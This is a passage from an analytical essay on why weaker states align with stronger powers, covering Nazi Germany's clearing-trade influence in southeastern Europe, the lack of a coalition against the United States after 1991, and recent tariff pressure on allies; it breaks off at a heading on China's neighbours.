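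The events of 1866, however, cannot separate the effect of losing Austria's protection from fear of Prussia. Königgrätz removed Austria but also showed what Prussia's army could do, and the annexation of Hanover showed what Prussia might do after a victory. German nationalism helped too, most clearly in Baden, and few rising leaders can offer their neighbours a shared nation. Even so, the customs union was 32 years old when its members went to war with Prussia, so economic dependence did not prevent opposition while they had another protector. Once they had none, which is Walt's condition for weak states to give in, that dependence mattered enough to get an unpopular military alliance through two parliaments.

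## Nazi Germany's trading partners, 1933 to 1941

In the 1930s Germany became the largest trading partner of every major country in southeastern Europe. Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia then signed the Tripartite Pact, the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan, between November 1940 and March 1941. This sequence looks like better evidence that trade leads weaker states to align with a stronger one than the case of Prussia, whose customs partners went to war with it despite 32 years in the same union. The economist Albert Hirschman made it a leading example in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the classic account of how trade gives one state influence over another.

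### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman distinguished two ways foreign trade adds to a state's power. Trade can supply imports a country needs for war, such as oil and metals. It also gives a government influence over its partners, because any government can stop its country's trade with another. The government may never have to threaten this openly, since a partner that would suffer badly from a stoppage will try not to provoke one.

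If the trade stopped, the smaller country's loss would depend on how much it gains from the trade and how easily it could find other buyers and suppliers or move its workers into other industries. The exporters who would lose most will also press their government to stay on good terms with the larger country. The larger country would lose something too, so its influence comes from the difference between the two losses. When one side would lose far more than the other, the relationship is called asymmetric dependence.

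Bulgaria in 1938 was an extreme case of dependence on German trade. By Hirschman's figures, Germany bought 59% of its exports and supplied 52% of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for only 1.5% of Germany's imports and 1.1% of its exports. If the trade had stopped overnight and Bulgaria had found other buyers for half of what Germany used to take, it would still have lost almost 30% of its exports, while Germany would have lost at most 1.5% of its imports. If another large country had been willing to take nine-tenths of those goods at a similar price, Bulgaria would have lost only about 6%, and a German threat to stop trading would have been much weaker, even with the same trade shares.

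The theory implies that a government seeking influence should pay high prices for goods from small, poor countries, especially goods they cannot easily sell elsewhere, because those countries would then have more to lose if the trade ended.

Southeastern Europe suited such a policy. Asenova (2013), in *Small State Autonomy in Hierarchical Regimes*, notes Hirschman's point that poor farming countries export similar goods and so trade little with one another. After 1918, trade within the region fell to a sixth of its pre-war volume. France was allied with several of these countries but came to account for only about 2% of Yugoslavia's trade. Even in 1938, Britain hesitated to double its quota for Hungarian Christmas turkeys, as the historian Ivan Berend recalls in Schönfeld's *Deutschland und Südosteuropa* (1997).

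### How the clearing agreements worked

Germany ran short of gold and foreign currency in the financial crisis of 1931, and clearing agreements let it import without either. A German firm that bought Bulgarian tobacco paid marks into an account that Bulgaria's central bank held in Berlin, and the central bank paid the tobacco exporter in Bulgarian leva. When a Bulgarian firm bought German machines, it paid leva to the central bank in Sofia, and the German manufacturer collected marks from the Berlin account. No money crossed the border, and Bulgaria could not convert the marks into pounds or dollars or spend them outside Germany.

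If Germany bought more from a smaller country than it sold there, marks piled up in the clearing account. The smaller country was then in effect lending to Germany and could get its money back only by buying more German goods. Germany's clearing debt to Yugoslavia, for example, rose from 223 million dinars at the end of 1934 to 465 million in March 1936.

Each government had to decide who would bear the delay in payment. Hungary, Bulgaria and Greece paid their exporters at once by creating new money against the blocked marks, which also helped pull their economies out of the Depression. Romania and Yugoslavia made exporters wait for the clearing account to balance. Yugoslav exporters who could not wait sold their claims at a discount, which by November 1935 came to about 30%, including fees and lost interest. In 1936 Yugoslavia allowed private clearing, and the mark's price fell from 17.6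 dinars to between 12.83 and 14.50, which made German goods cheaper for Yugoslavs. Asenova takes this as a sign that Yugoslavia's bargaining position had improved.

Bulgaria signed a clearing agreement with Germany in 1932, and Hungary and Yugoslavia did so in 1934. Romania waited until 1935 because it preferred to sell its oil for hard currency. Germany offered more than world prices for Bulgarian tobacco and Romanian oil, and it paid 7 marks more per 100 kilos for Yugoslav lard than for American lard.

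The table shows how quickly Germany's share of trade grew. The early Hungarian figures come from Berend and the rest from Asenova, whose 1938 figures for Bulgaria are a few points higher than Hirschman's.

| Country | Exports going to Germany, 1930–34 | 1936 | 1938 | Imports coming from Germany, 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 31% | 48% | 63% | 58% |
| Hungary | 12% (1929) | 24% (1937) | 50% | 48% |
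| Romania | 15% | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Yugoslavia | 11% | 24% | 50% | 50% |
| Greece | 19% | 36% | 43% | 32% |

The 1938 jump in Germany's share of Hungarian and Yugoslav exports is misleading. The share roughly doubled for both countries, even though Germany's purchases fell between 1937 and 1938, from 114 million to 110 million marks for Hungary and from 132 million to 108 million for Yugoslavia. The likely reason is that Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in October, so sales to those places now counted as sales to Germany. If so, these annexations created much of the dependence that some historians regard as preparation for conquest.

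### Hungary and Bulgaria

Hungary had lost about two-thirds of its territory after the First World War, and every government in Budapest wanted some of it back. Bulgaria had lost southern Dobruja to Romania in 1913 and its Aegean coast a few years later. Both were what Schweller calls jackals, states that join a stronger aggressor to share in its gains, and Hitler let them take some of the land they wanted.

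Hungary's leaders were cautious about siding with Germany. In August 1938 Hitler offered them land in Czechoslovakia if Hungary joined an attack, but they declined because they feared a wider war. They took their share in November, after Britain and France had given way at Munich and the danger had passed. In February 1939 Hungary joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, a German-led agreement against communism that did not oblige it to fight. That September it refused to let German troops cross its territory to attack Poland.

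In August 1940 Germany and Italy awarded Hungary northern Transylvania, then part of Romania, and on 20 November Hungary joined the Tripartite Pact. In December its prime minister, Pál Teleki, signed a treaty of friendship with Yugoslavia. He killed himself the following April, when German troops were about to attack Yugoslavia through Hungary. Hungary joined the attack anyway and gained more land.

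Bulgaria depended on Germany for more of its trade than any of its neighbours did, but it held out longer than Hungary before joining the Tripartite Pact. It recovered southern Dobruja in September 1940 with German support. Two months later Tsar Boris put off Hitler's invitation to join the pact, and also turned down a mutual assistance treaty with the Soviet Union. Bulgaria signed only on 1 March 1941, when a German army was crossing the Danube from Romania on its way to Greece. It then occupied parts of Greece and Yugoslavia, but it never declared war on the Soviet Union. Bulgaria's territorial claims explain why it leaned towards Germany for years, but the German army on the Danube better explains why it signed when it did.

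### Romania and Yugoslavia

Romania held land that Hungary, Bulgaria and the Soviet Union wanted back, so it had good reason to defend the existing borders. It relied on France and on the Little Entente, a pact with Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. But the pact obliged its members to act only against Hungary, so it did nothing to stop Germany.

*Imperial Institutions* (Gross 2010) dates Romania's first shift towards Germany to 1936, when King Carol dismissed Nicolae Titulescu, his pro-French foreign minister. Officials who favoured Germany argued that only the German market could absorb Romania's crops. German troops had also moved back into the Rhineland that March, which made it harder for France to help its eastern allies by attacking Germany from the west.

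On 23 March 1939, eight days after German troops entered Prague, Romania signed a treaty that gave Germany a quarter of Romania's oil production and redirected Romanian farming and industry towards German needs. According to Asenova, a French observer in Bucharest thought the government was giving way to Germany because it feared the Soviet Union. Romania was still hedging, though, and three weeks later accepted a guarantee from Britain and France.

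France signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June 1940. Four days later the Soviet Union demanded Bessarabia and northern Bukovina, and Romania gave them up. On 1 July Romania renounced the British guarantee and asked Germany for protection. In return it had to give northern Transylvania to Hungary and southern Dobruja to Bulgaria. King Carol II lost his throne, German troops arrived in October, and Romania joined the Tripartite Pact on 23 November. Germany had just made it give up a large part of its territory, but no other state could protect the rest from the Soviet Union.

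Yugoslavia had less to gain from joining. By early 1941 Germany, Italy or one of their partners lay across all its borders except the one with Greece. Prince Paul, the regent, sympathised with Britain, but Britain could offer him little help. His government signed the pact on 25 March, after Germany promised not to ask for troops or passage through the country. Two days later army officers overthrew the government, and crowds in Belgrade celebrated.

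The new government said that it would respect existing agreements, but Hitler ordered an invasion on the day of the coup. Germany attacked on 6 April, and the Yugoslav army surrendered 11 days later. The officers had staged the coup even though Yugoslavia was selling half its exports to Germany, including, by Gross's figures, 99% of its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium.

### Poland and Greece, which refused

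Poland had been on fairly good terms with Germany since the two signed a non-aggression agreement in 1934. After Munich it took a piece of Czechoslovakia, as Hungary did. In October 1938 Germany asked for the return of Danzig, a German road and railway across Polish territory, and Polish membership of the Anti-Comintern Pact. In exchange it offered to guarantee Poland's borders, and later hinted at gains in Soviet Ukraine.

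Poland refused repeatedly, for the last time on 26 March 1939, five days before Britain promised to defend Polish independence. Poland had an alliance with France, but it decided without knowing that Britain would fight. Its leaders doubted that German demands would stop at Danzig. Czechoslovakia's experience was a clear example of Savic and Shirkey's commitment problem. It had given up its border regions in return for promises, and within six months Germany had occupied Prague.

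Germany bought only about 15% of Poland's exports in 1937, so one could argue that Poland refused because it depended little on German trade. Greece is harder to explain if trade decides alignment. It sent 43% of its exports to Germany in 1938, a larger share than Romania did. Yet it accepted a British guarantee in April 1939, fought off an Italian invasion in the autumn of 1940, and then fought Germany. It helped that the British navy could reach Greece but not Romania. Hirschman allowed for such cases by accepting that dependence is also affected by how much punishment the smaller country is willing to take.

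### Why they joined when they did

| Country | Exports going to Germany, 1938 | Territory | Possible protector | Joined the Tripartite Pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 50% | Wanted land and got it | None | 20 November 1940 |
| Romania | 36% | Lost land to three neighbours | France, until June 1940 | 23 November 1940 |
| Bulgaria | 63% | Wanted land and got it | The Soviet Union, whose offer it refused | 1 March 1941 |
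| Yugoslavia | 50% | Wanted little | France, until June 1940; then Britain, weakly | 25 March 1941, with a coup two days later |
| Greece | 43% | Wanted little | Britain | Never |
| Poland | About 15% (1937) | Would have lost Danzig | France, then also Britain | Never |

Countries' shares of trade with Germany in 1938 poorly predict the order in which they signed. Bulgaria was the most dependent but signed third, and Romania signed second although it was less dependent than Greece, which never signed. The 1938 shares understate how dependent these countries had become by 1940, when the war had closed most of their other markets, but the war had closed those markets to Greece too.

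The promise of territory explains why Hungary and Bulgaria sided with Germany, but not why Romania did so just after losing land with German approval. In the summer of 1940, Romania was mainly trying to keep the land it had left. It also hoped to recover Bessarabia, which was partly why it joined the attack on the Soviet Union in 1941.

Fear probably explains when Bulgaria and Yugoslavia signed, since both had German troops close by. It is much less useful for predicting which states would sign at all. Poland had as much reason as any of them to fear Germany, and it refused partly because it feared what would follow a concession.

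The loss of an alternative protector fits the timing best. Despite years of growing trade, none of the four had a military alliance with Germany before France fell, and all four signed the pact within about nine months of its defeat. That defeat also showed how strong the German army was, so, as with Königgrätz in 1866, it is hard to separate the loss of a protector from fear of the winner. Romania offers the clearest evidence. A Soviet ultimatum drove it to ask for German protection, so it was looking for a new protector as well as trying to appease a threat. In Walt's terms, it was balancing against the Soviet Union even as it joined the strongest power on the continent.

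Old quarrels over territory help explain why these states responded to the fall of France by joining Germany instead of combining against it. Hungary and Bulgaria cared more about recovering land from their neighbours than about limiting German power. Germany could therefore give one country's territory to another and still keep both on its side, because Romania and Hungary each feared that Germany would favour the other.

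### Did trade give Germany political control?

The financial journalist Paul Einzig called German trade policy a "bloodless invasion" in 1938. According to Berend's summary in Schönfeld's volume, the historian David Kaiser argued that Hitler, by penetrating the region's economies, had won the first battle of the war before the war began. Several economic historians think this is an overstatement.

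In Larry Neal's figures, which Asenova reproduces, Hungary's export prices relative to its import prices in trade with Germany rose from 90 in 1933 to 111 in 1935 (1929 = 100). Romania's rose from 56 in 1933 to 77 in 1937. Neal warned that prices in inconvertible marks are hard to interpret, but the figures don't suggest that Germany was exploiting its partners. Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin found that the clearing agreements did not greatly redirect trade towards Germany.

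*Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (Ritschl 2001) uses Germany's secret foreign exchange records for 1938 to 1940 to show that trade policy alone had only a small effect and that massive exploitation generally began with military occupation. Part of the region's earlier dependence on Germany came from the collapse of its trade with the Soviet Union, and after Ritschl adjusted the figures, the regional pattern looked much as it had in 1913. Alan Milward argued that the smaller countries benefited from the arrangement and that Germany gained little political control from it.

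Much of this is evidence against exploitation but not against influence. Hirschman's theory predicts that a country seeking influence will pay its partners well, so good prices for Hungarian farmers are consistent with Germany seeking influence. Jonathan Kirshner argues that Germany aimed to trap its neighbours and change what they wanted. The more a country sold to Germany, the more blocked marks it held and the more it stood to lose by leaving.

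Gross gives a small example of how German organisations won over officials. The director of Yugoslavia's trade museum was ardently pro-French and spoke no German. He had become trade minister by 1935, when the Leipzig trade fair paid for him to visit. That December he approved an official Yugoslav exhibition there. By 1938 Germany supplied 58% of Romania's imported machinery and 48% of Yugoslavia's.

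These ties gave Germany raw materials and sympathetic officials, but there is little sign that they determined which side a country would take in a war. Even Romania's largest economic concession, the treaty of March 1939, came just after Germany had shown what it could do by force when it occupied Prague. The occupation also gave Germany the Škoda works, which had supplied many of Romania's and Yugoslavia's weapons, so Germany could now delay deliveries when it wanted something from either country. Neither could easily find another supplier, so this leverage closely matched Hirschman's description, but Germany had acquired it by conquest.

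## Why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991

When France fell in 1940, the states of southeastern Europe lost a possible protector against Germany. The dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991 had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Cuba, Syria and Vietnam lost their patron, and no remaining state came close to matching the United States, a situation scholars call unipolarity.

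Weak states did not resist the United States because they had nobody to resist with. It is harder to explain why China, Russia, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and India did not resist either. They had money and armies, and most of them had nuclear weapons or soon acquired them. Together they could have formed a serious counter-coalition, and several well-known scholars expected some of them to.

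### A prediction with a deadline

In 1993 Waltz wrote that "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) quotes this as the claim it tests. Waltz's reasoning had not changed since 1979. He expected Japan, China and a German or European state to become great powers, thought Japan would probably acquire nuclear weapons, and doubted that NATO would outlive the Soviet threat by many years.

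In *The Unipolar Illusion*, also published in 1993, Christopher Layne argued that economies grow at different rates and that American primacy would give rivals a reason to turn their growth into military power. Waltz gave no date for the end of unipolarity, but Layne expected it between 2000 and 2010.

Most other powers did not try to balance against the United States after 1991. Germany roughly halved its armed forces over the next two decades. Japan kept its defence budget at about 1% of national income, stayed non-nuclear, and in 1997 agreed to closer military cooperation with the United States. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004. Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001, but it did not oblige either to fight for the other. China came closest to balancing through its own military build-up, which sped up after the United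 States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996.

Whether the new NATO members were balancing or bandwagoning again depends on the definition. Poland joined mainly because it feared Russia, so in Walt's terms it was balancing. Kaufman and colleagues call an action balancing only if it aims to check a state that might dominate the whole system. By that rule, Poland bandwagoned with the United States. Walt's definition explains Poland's motives better, but it doesn't help much in determining whether anyone was trying to limit American power.

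### Distance and intentions

Walt argued that the United States, despite its power, did not threaten the states that could have opposed it. Oceans separate it from the other great powers, which are close to one another. Japan worries about China, India about China and Pakistan, and Poland about Russia, so a strong but distant ally is useful to each of them.

American conduct gave other states some reason to believe that the United States, unlike Napoleonic France or Nazi Germany, did not want their territory. When France told American forces to leave in 1966, they left. When the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty on military bases in 1991, the United States gave up Subic Bay, its largest naval base in Asia, within about a year.

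The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is a good test of this explanation because it made American intentions look worse without making the United States much stronger. Several observers began to call the United States a revisionist state, one that wants to overturn existing arrangements (Cooley, Nexon and Ward, 2019, *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*). Public opinion of the United States fell steeply across Europe. But no ally left NATO, and no great power offered Iraq military protection.

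Walt's defenders can reply that French and German leaders objected to the war without fearing that the United States would attack them. That seems right, and it means the theory predicts a military coalition only when states fear for their own safety. A leader can therefore do a lot that others dislike without facing one.

### Too strong to catch

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the other powers did not balance against the United States because they were unable to. The United States led in military power, wealth and technology at the same time, whereas earlier leading states had each been weak in some area. Britain in the nineteenth century had the strongest navy but a small army, and the Soviet Union had a huge army but a much smaller economy than the United States.

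Geography made it harder still to catch up. If China armed itself heavily enough to challenge the United States, it would frighten Japan and India first, giving them more reason to work with Washington. States could have combined their strength in a coalition, but they would have had to trust one another, share the costs and agree on a plan. *World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2008) argues that a state this far ahead escapes the constraint that balancing puts on weaker leaders.

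This argument explains the response to the 2003 Iraq War better than Walt's theory does. Governments opposed the war openly, but none tried to match American forces, which they had no prospect of doing. The argument doesn't explain as well why rich allies such as Germany chose to disarm. A state that has given up on balancing can still want strong forces of its own, so Germany must also have felt fairly safe.

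Scholars who favoured American primacy often combined the two explanations. As Layne summarised their position in 2006, other states could not realistically hope to balance against the United States and had no reason to, because its hegemony was benevolent. But if other states hold back because they are too weak, the leader can treat them badly without uniting them, whereas bad treatment could unite states that hold back because they are content.

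China's growth has since provided a partial test of whether weakness alone kept other states from opposing the United States. China's economy was about 12% the size of America's in 2000 and about three-quarters in 2021, measured at market exchange rates. If weakness had been the only obstacle, many states should have used this opportunity to oppose the United States. Russia did move closer to China, and in February 2022 the two announced a friendship with "no limits". But Japan, Australia and the Philippines moved closer to the United States, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Weakness may explain why Russia and China did so little in the 1990s, but threats nearer home explain the choices of America's allies much better.

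Scholars still dispute whether Waltz was wrong or only early. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, accepts that scholars in Waltz's tradition may have correctly predicted the return of great-power politics. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023) disputes that unipolarity has ended at all. It argues that before 1945 the important alliances were between roughly equal great powers, and a single defection could upset the balance overnight. In 1801 the Russian emperor Paul I seriously considered joining Napoleon, which alarmed Britain so much that some historians suspect British involvement in his murder. Today most real alliances tie smaller states to the United States, and few of those states could change the balance by leaving.

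### Institutions that tied the leader's hands

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry examined the commitment problem facing a state that has just won a major conflict. He argued that after 1945 the United States made its promises of restraint believable by working through institutions such as NATO and the world trade system. These institutions gave weaker states a say in decisions, made American policy easier to predict, and made it harder for Washington to change course. In return, weaker states accepted American leadership. The institutions were already in place when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

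European governments used the World Trade Organization's court-like procedure to get American steel tariffs lifted, so they did not need to form an alliance. President George W. Bush imposed the tariffs in March 2002. The European Union and others complained to the WTO, which ruled against the United States in November 2003. The EU could then retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December.

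Institutions restrained the United States much less on issues it cared more about. It went to war against Serbia in 1999 and Iraq in 2003 without authorisation from the UN Security Council. If institutional restraint had been the main obstacle to a counter-coalition, one should have begun to form in 2003. Ikenberry himself was alarmed, and wrote that Bush's "new imperial grand strategy" presented a very different United States. But the allies seem to have treated the Iraq war as an exception, or valued the alliance enough to tolerate it.

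### Resistance without armies

Robert Pape argued in 2005 that resistance to the United States had already begun, but that scholars were missing it because they were looking for military alliances. He used the term "soft balancing" for the use of non-military means to delay, frustrate or undermine a superpower's aggressive policies. States might refuse to let the superpower use their territory, delay it through diplomacy, or strengthen economic ties that exclude it. Pape thought that these steps could also build trust among states, and that a military coalition might follow if the United States kept acting alone.

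The Iraq war was his main example. France, Germany and Russia worked together to deny the United States a Security Council resolution. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament voted not to let American troops invade from Turkish soil, so a division meant to attack from the north had to enter through Kuwait, weeks late. Allies had paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 war against Iraq, but the United States paid nearly all the cost of the 2003 war.

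Brooks and Wohlforth replied in the same issue of the journal *International Security* that states obstruct one another all the time, for reasons that have nothing to do with the balance of power. To show soft balancing, one has to rule out the ordinary reasons. They went through the most prominent cases and found ordinary reasons in each:

- Russia sold weapons to China because its arms factories had lost most of their orders at home.
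- Russia helped Iran build a nuclear power station for the money and to keep its nuclear industry in work.
- The European Union planned a joint military force to deal with crises, such as those in the Balkans, in which the United States might not want to take part.
- Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was behind in the polls in 2002 when he came out against war in Iraq, which most German voters opposed.

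Kaufman and colleagues report a related complaint from Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, who found soft balancing "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". Some governments spoke openly of limiting American power. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that French foreign policy aimed at "making the world of tomorrow composed of several poles, not just one". But France did not build up its forces to achieve this, and it rejoined NATO's military command in 2009.

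Layne took a middle position. He accepted that Europeans did not fear an American attack, but thought they might still build up their forces so that they could act without American permission, which he called leash-slipping. The idea is useful because allies do have this motive, though for a long time they did very little about it.

Cooley and colleagues sort these cases more clearly, by whether a state objects to how much military power the leader has, to the rules and arrangements the leader upholds, or to both. They call a state that objects only to the arrangements reformist, one that objects only to the distribution of power positionalist, and one that objects to both revolutionary. France and Germany in 2003 look reformist. They wanted the United States to go through the Security Council but did not much mind that it had the largest armed forces. The leader can be reformist too, so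 a state that benefits from its leading position can still end up attacking its own system.

I think Pape's cases support a narrower claim than the one he made. They show that weaker states can make it harder for a leader to carry out a policy they dislike, but they do not show that a coalition was forming. The coalition he thought might follow never formed.

### The security curve

Waltz admitted that he could not predict when a balance of power would form. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi tries to predict how much power a state can gather before one forms. He measures power as a state's share of the capabilities in the system, and security as the state's probability of survival. As the share rises from almost nothing, security rises, then falls, then rises again.

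A weak state is an unattractive ally and an easy target, so at first any growth helps it. Its allies welcome the extra strength, and although its opponents may dislike it, the threat is too small to justify the effort of organising against it.

Once a state and its allies are strong enough to deter an attack, further growth in the state's power does little to protect the allies but gives the state more control over them. Eventually some allies fear the state more than their enemies, and they leave. Their departure encourages the state's opponents, and neutral states begin to ask what will happen to them if one side wins outright. Fiammenghi calls the point beyond which growth reduces the state's security the "security threshold."

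If the state keeps growing anyway, it may reach a point where all the others together could not defeat it. Fiammenghi calls this point the absolute security threshold. Opposing the state is then useless, and its security rises again.

| Leader's share of military capabilities | What other states do, on balance | Leader's security |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about a third | Tolerate or join it | Rises |
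| About a third to 45% | Leave it and combine against it | Falls |
| Above about 45% | Give up opposing it | Rises again |

The one-third figure comes from European history and the 45% figure mostly from logic. A leader with half of all capabilities would equal everyone else combined, but coalitions never use their full strength, so Fiammenghi sets the threshold a little lower. A leader with 45% faces rivals with 55%, which implies that a coalition wastes about 18% of its strength, a generous view of coalitions. If they wasted half, a leader with just over a third of all capabilities could already beat everyone else, and the dangerous middle part of the curve would disappear. Neutral states also lower the threshold. Suppose the leader has 40% of capabilities and the others 60%, but states with 15% stay neutral. The coalition then has 45%, which is worth only about 37% after the same waste,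 so the leader is already safe at 40%.

A few strong opponents can outweigh many weak followers, so Fiammenghi does not count how many states take each side. Most of Europe's smaller states sided with Napoleon at some point, but Austria, Britain and Russia were the ones that could endanger him. Fiammenghi judges that France was less safe in 1807, when it was the strongest power, than in 1739–40, when it was weaker, and that Germany was stronger but less secure in 1908 than in 1887.

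On this account, the United States was lucky in how it became dominant. A state that gains power steadily must pass through the middle of the curve, where other states combine against it. While the United States was rising, the Soviet Union roughly matched it. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the American share of power jumped past the upper threshold without anyone planning it, and other states had no time to react. Fiammenghi allows that the same can happen when a leader rises too fast for others to oppose it effectively.

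A leader can also stay near the first threshold. Britain did this after 1815, when it took no territory on the European mainland and so remained free to change partners. It worked with France to restrain Russia in the 1830s, worked with Russia to restrain France in 1840, and fought Russia in the Crimean War. A more ambitious state can try to reduce opposition by giving benefits to potential opponents.

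The curve reconciles theories that seem to contradict each other, but it has some weaknesses. Fiammenghi calls the one-third figure fairly arbitrary. The theory also largely leaves out nuclear weapons, which let Russia and China feel reasonably sure of survival however far ahead the United States was. The third part of the curve suggests that both should have joined the American side, and these weapons may be why neither did. Fiammenghi says they had little choice but to acquiesce, which is closer to accommodation than to bandwagoning.

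### Land powers and sea powers

The one-third figure comes from Jack Levy and William Thompson, who studied the great powers of Europe from 1495 to 1999. They measured each state's share of the great powers' military resources and checked whether others allied against the leader. Once a continental power held about a third, the others tended to combine against it, and they were much less likely to do so against weaker leaders. This is good evidence for balancing, but only against land powers that were close to dominating Europe.

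Levy and Thompson then asked the same question about the leading naval power, a position held in turn by Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they report that great powers did not balance against sea powers that posed comparable threats of dominance. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they report that as the leading sea power's share of naval power grew, coalitions against it became rarer and smaller, while alliances with it became more frequent and larger. If that is the normal pattern, there was no reason to expect a coalition against the United States after 1991.

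They argue that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. A navy can blockade a country but cannot occupy it. In *By Land or by Sea* (2025), the historian Sarah Paine argues that after the Industrial Revolution, states could gain power more easily through industry and trade than through conquest, and that trade depended on open seas. Other states could prosper under a leader that kept the seas open, though they rarely can under a neighbour with a large army.

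Sea powers still provoke opposition when they interfere with other countries' trade. Levy and Thompson write that the threat from global powers "derives from what they do", whereas the threat from continental powers "derives from who they are". In 1780, for example, while Britain was fighting its American colonies, France and Spain, it stopped and searched neutral ships. Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a League of Armed Neutrality to protect their shipping, and several other states joined later.

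Fiammenghi, who does not use the naval figures, objects that Portugal and the Netherlands were never close to dominating anyone, so it is unsurprising that no coalition formed against them. This objection is fair for the earliest cases and weakens the overall count, but it applies much less to nineteenth-century Britain or the United States. A harder problem is that the United States is not purely a sea power. It has kept large ground forces in Europe and Asia since 1945, and it conquered Iraq in about three weeks. However, its allies invited most of those forces, and the war in Iraq fits the rule that states oppose a sea power in response to its actions.

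### How often one state came to dominate

Europe may also be a poor guide to the rest of history. Kaufman and colleagues point out that scholars built balance-of-power theory on European evidence and then tested it mostly on the same evidence. They had specialists write eight case studies of other state systems, two of them on Rome. The specialists examined whether states tried to check the strongest among them, and whether they succeeded.

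| System | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated, then fell to Babylonians and Medes |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Greek cities held Persia off |
| Mediterranean | From about 200 BCE | Rome dominated |
| India | About 600–232 BCE | The Maurya empire dominated |
| China | To 221 BCE | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | Aztec and Inca empires, then Spain, dominated large regions |
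| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China headed a fairly stable hierarchy |

In most of the systems, one state ended up dominating. Other states had often tried to stop it, but late or without enough partners. Some left the task to others, and many were unsure which of several strong neighbours was the real danger. The rising state could exploit both problems by buying off its opponents one at a time.

Qin's conquest of China is the clearest example. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin destroyed six rival kingdoms one after another. Qi, the farthest away, had been at peace with Qin for decades, and ancient historians report that Qin bribed Qi's ministers. Qi did nothing while the other five fell, then surrendered almost without a fight.

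Single-state dominance looks just as common in other surveys. *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) finds that every complex and hierarchical system went through sequences in which one state rose above the others. Daniel Nexon reviewed the book by Kaufman and colleagues alongside three other books and concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, on Duck of Minerva, that the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory do not hold up against the evidence.

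These findings are strong evidence against the idea that balancing always succeeds in the end. They are weaker evidence about the United States, because dominance in most of these cases meant conquest. In farming societies, more land meant more wealth and more soldiers, so each victory provided resources for the next. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and the United States never had that over Russia or China. Modern nationalism also makes conquered people much harder to rule.

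Europe's record of balancing may owe a lot to powers outside its core. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that new powers from the edges, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the European balance. The international system now covers the whole world, so any future counterweight has to emerge from within it, as China has.

### Tariffs and pressure on allies since 2025

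In American policy debates, the old disagreement continues between primacists and restrainers. According to Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank on the restrainers' side, primacists believe that global hegemony is stable, while restrainers believe that pursuing it provokes other powers to balance. Donald Trump's second term tested these views again, because Washington began putting heavy pressure on the countries that had been most content with its lead.

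In early 2026, Walt argued in *The Predatory Hegemon* that the United States was using its position to extract concessions from both allies and rivals, and that this would push them to reduce their dependence on it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar case at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, saying that great powers had turned tariffs and supply chains into weapons and calling on middle powers to act together.

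The new trade deals that people usually cite as the beginnings of balancing are a form of hedging, because they do not pool resources against the United States. Just before the Davos speech, Canada agreed to admit a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff, and China agreed to cut its duties on Canadian canola. The European Union and India concluded a trade agreement later that month, after talks that had begun in 2007. Such deals give each country another place to sell, which weakens the sort of leverage that Hirschman described.

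Other evidence suggests that states have accommodated the United States. In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and did not retaliate. Japan accepted the same rate and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035. The increase could one day let Europeans act without Washington, as Layne expected, but Trump had demanded it and they were mainly worried about Russia. China, acting alone, retaliated with tariffs and limits on rare-earth exports, and won a truce.

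The dispute over Greenland in January 2026 came closest to joint resistance. Trump wanted the island, which belongs to Denmark, and several European countries sent small numbers of soldiers there. Trump threatened eight countries with new tariffs, the EU discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American goods, and Trump withdrew the threat within days. Levy and Thompson would expect a continental power to demand an ally's territory, and the demand united European governments faster than a year of tariffs had. But their cooperation against Washington was brief, and they still relied on American forces to deter Russia.

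## China's neighbours and trading partners

China's economy grew by about 10% a year from 1978, when its market reforms began, to 2010. No other large economy of the time grew so fast for so long. *International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2020) estimates that in 1980 growth in Japan affected other countries' incomes more than growth anywhere else, and that by 2010 growth in China had the largest effect.

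The theories make different predictions about China's neighbours. China has a large army and land borders with 14 countries, so Levy and Thompson's findings suggest that its neighbours would come to oppose it. Hirschman's theory suggests that trade would draw them towards China. Most of them also had a strong alternative protector, which Romania lacked in 1940.

### Do East Asian states accommodate China?

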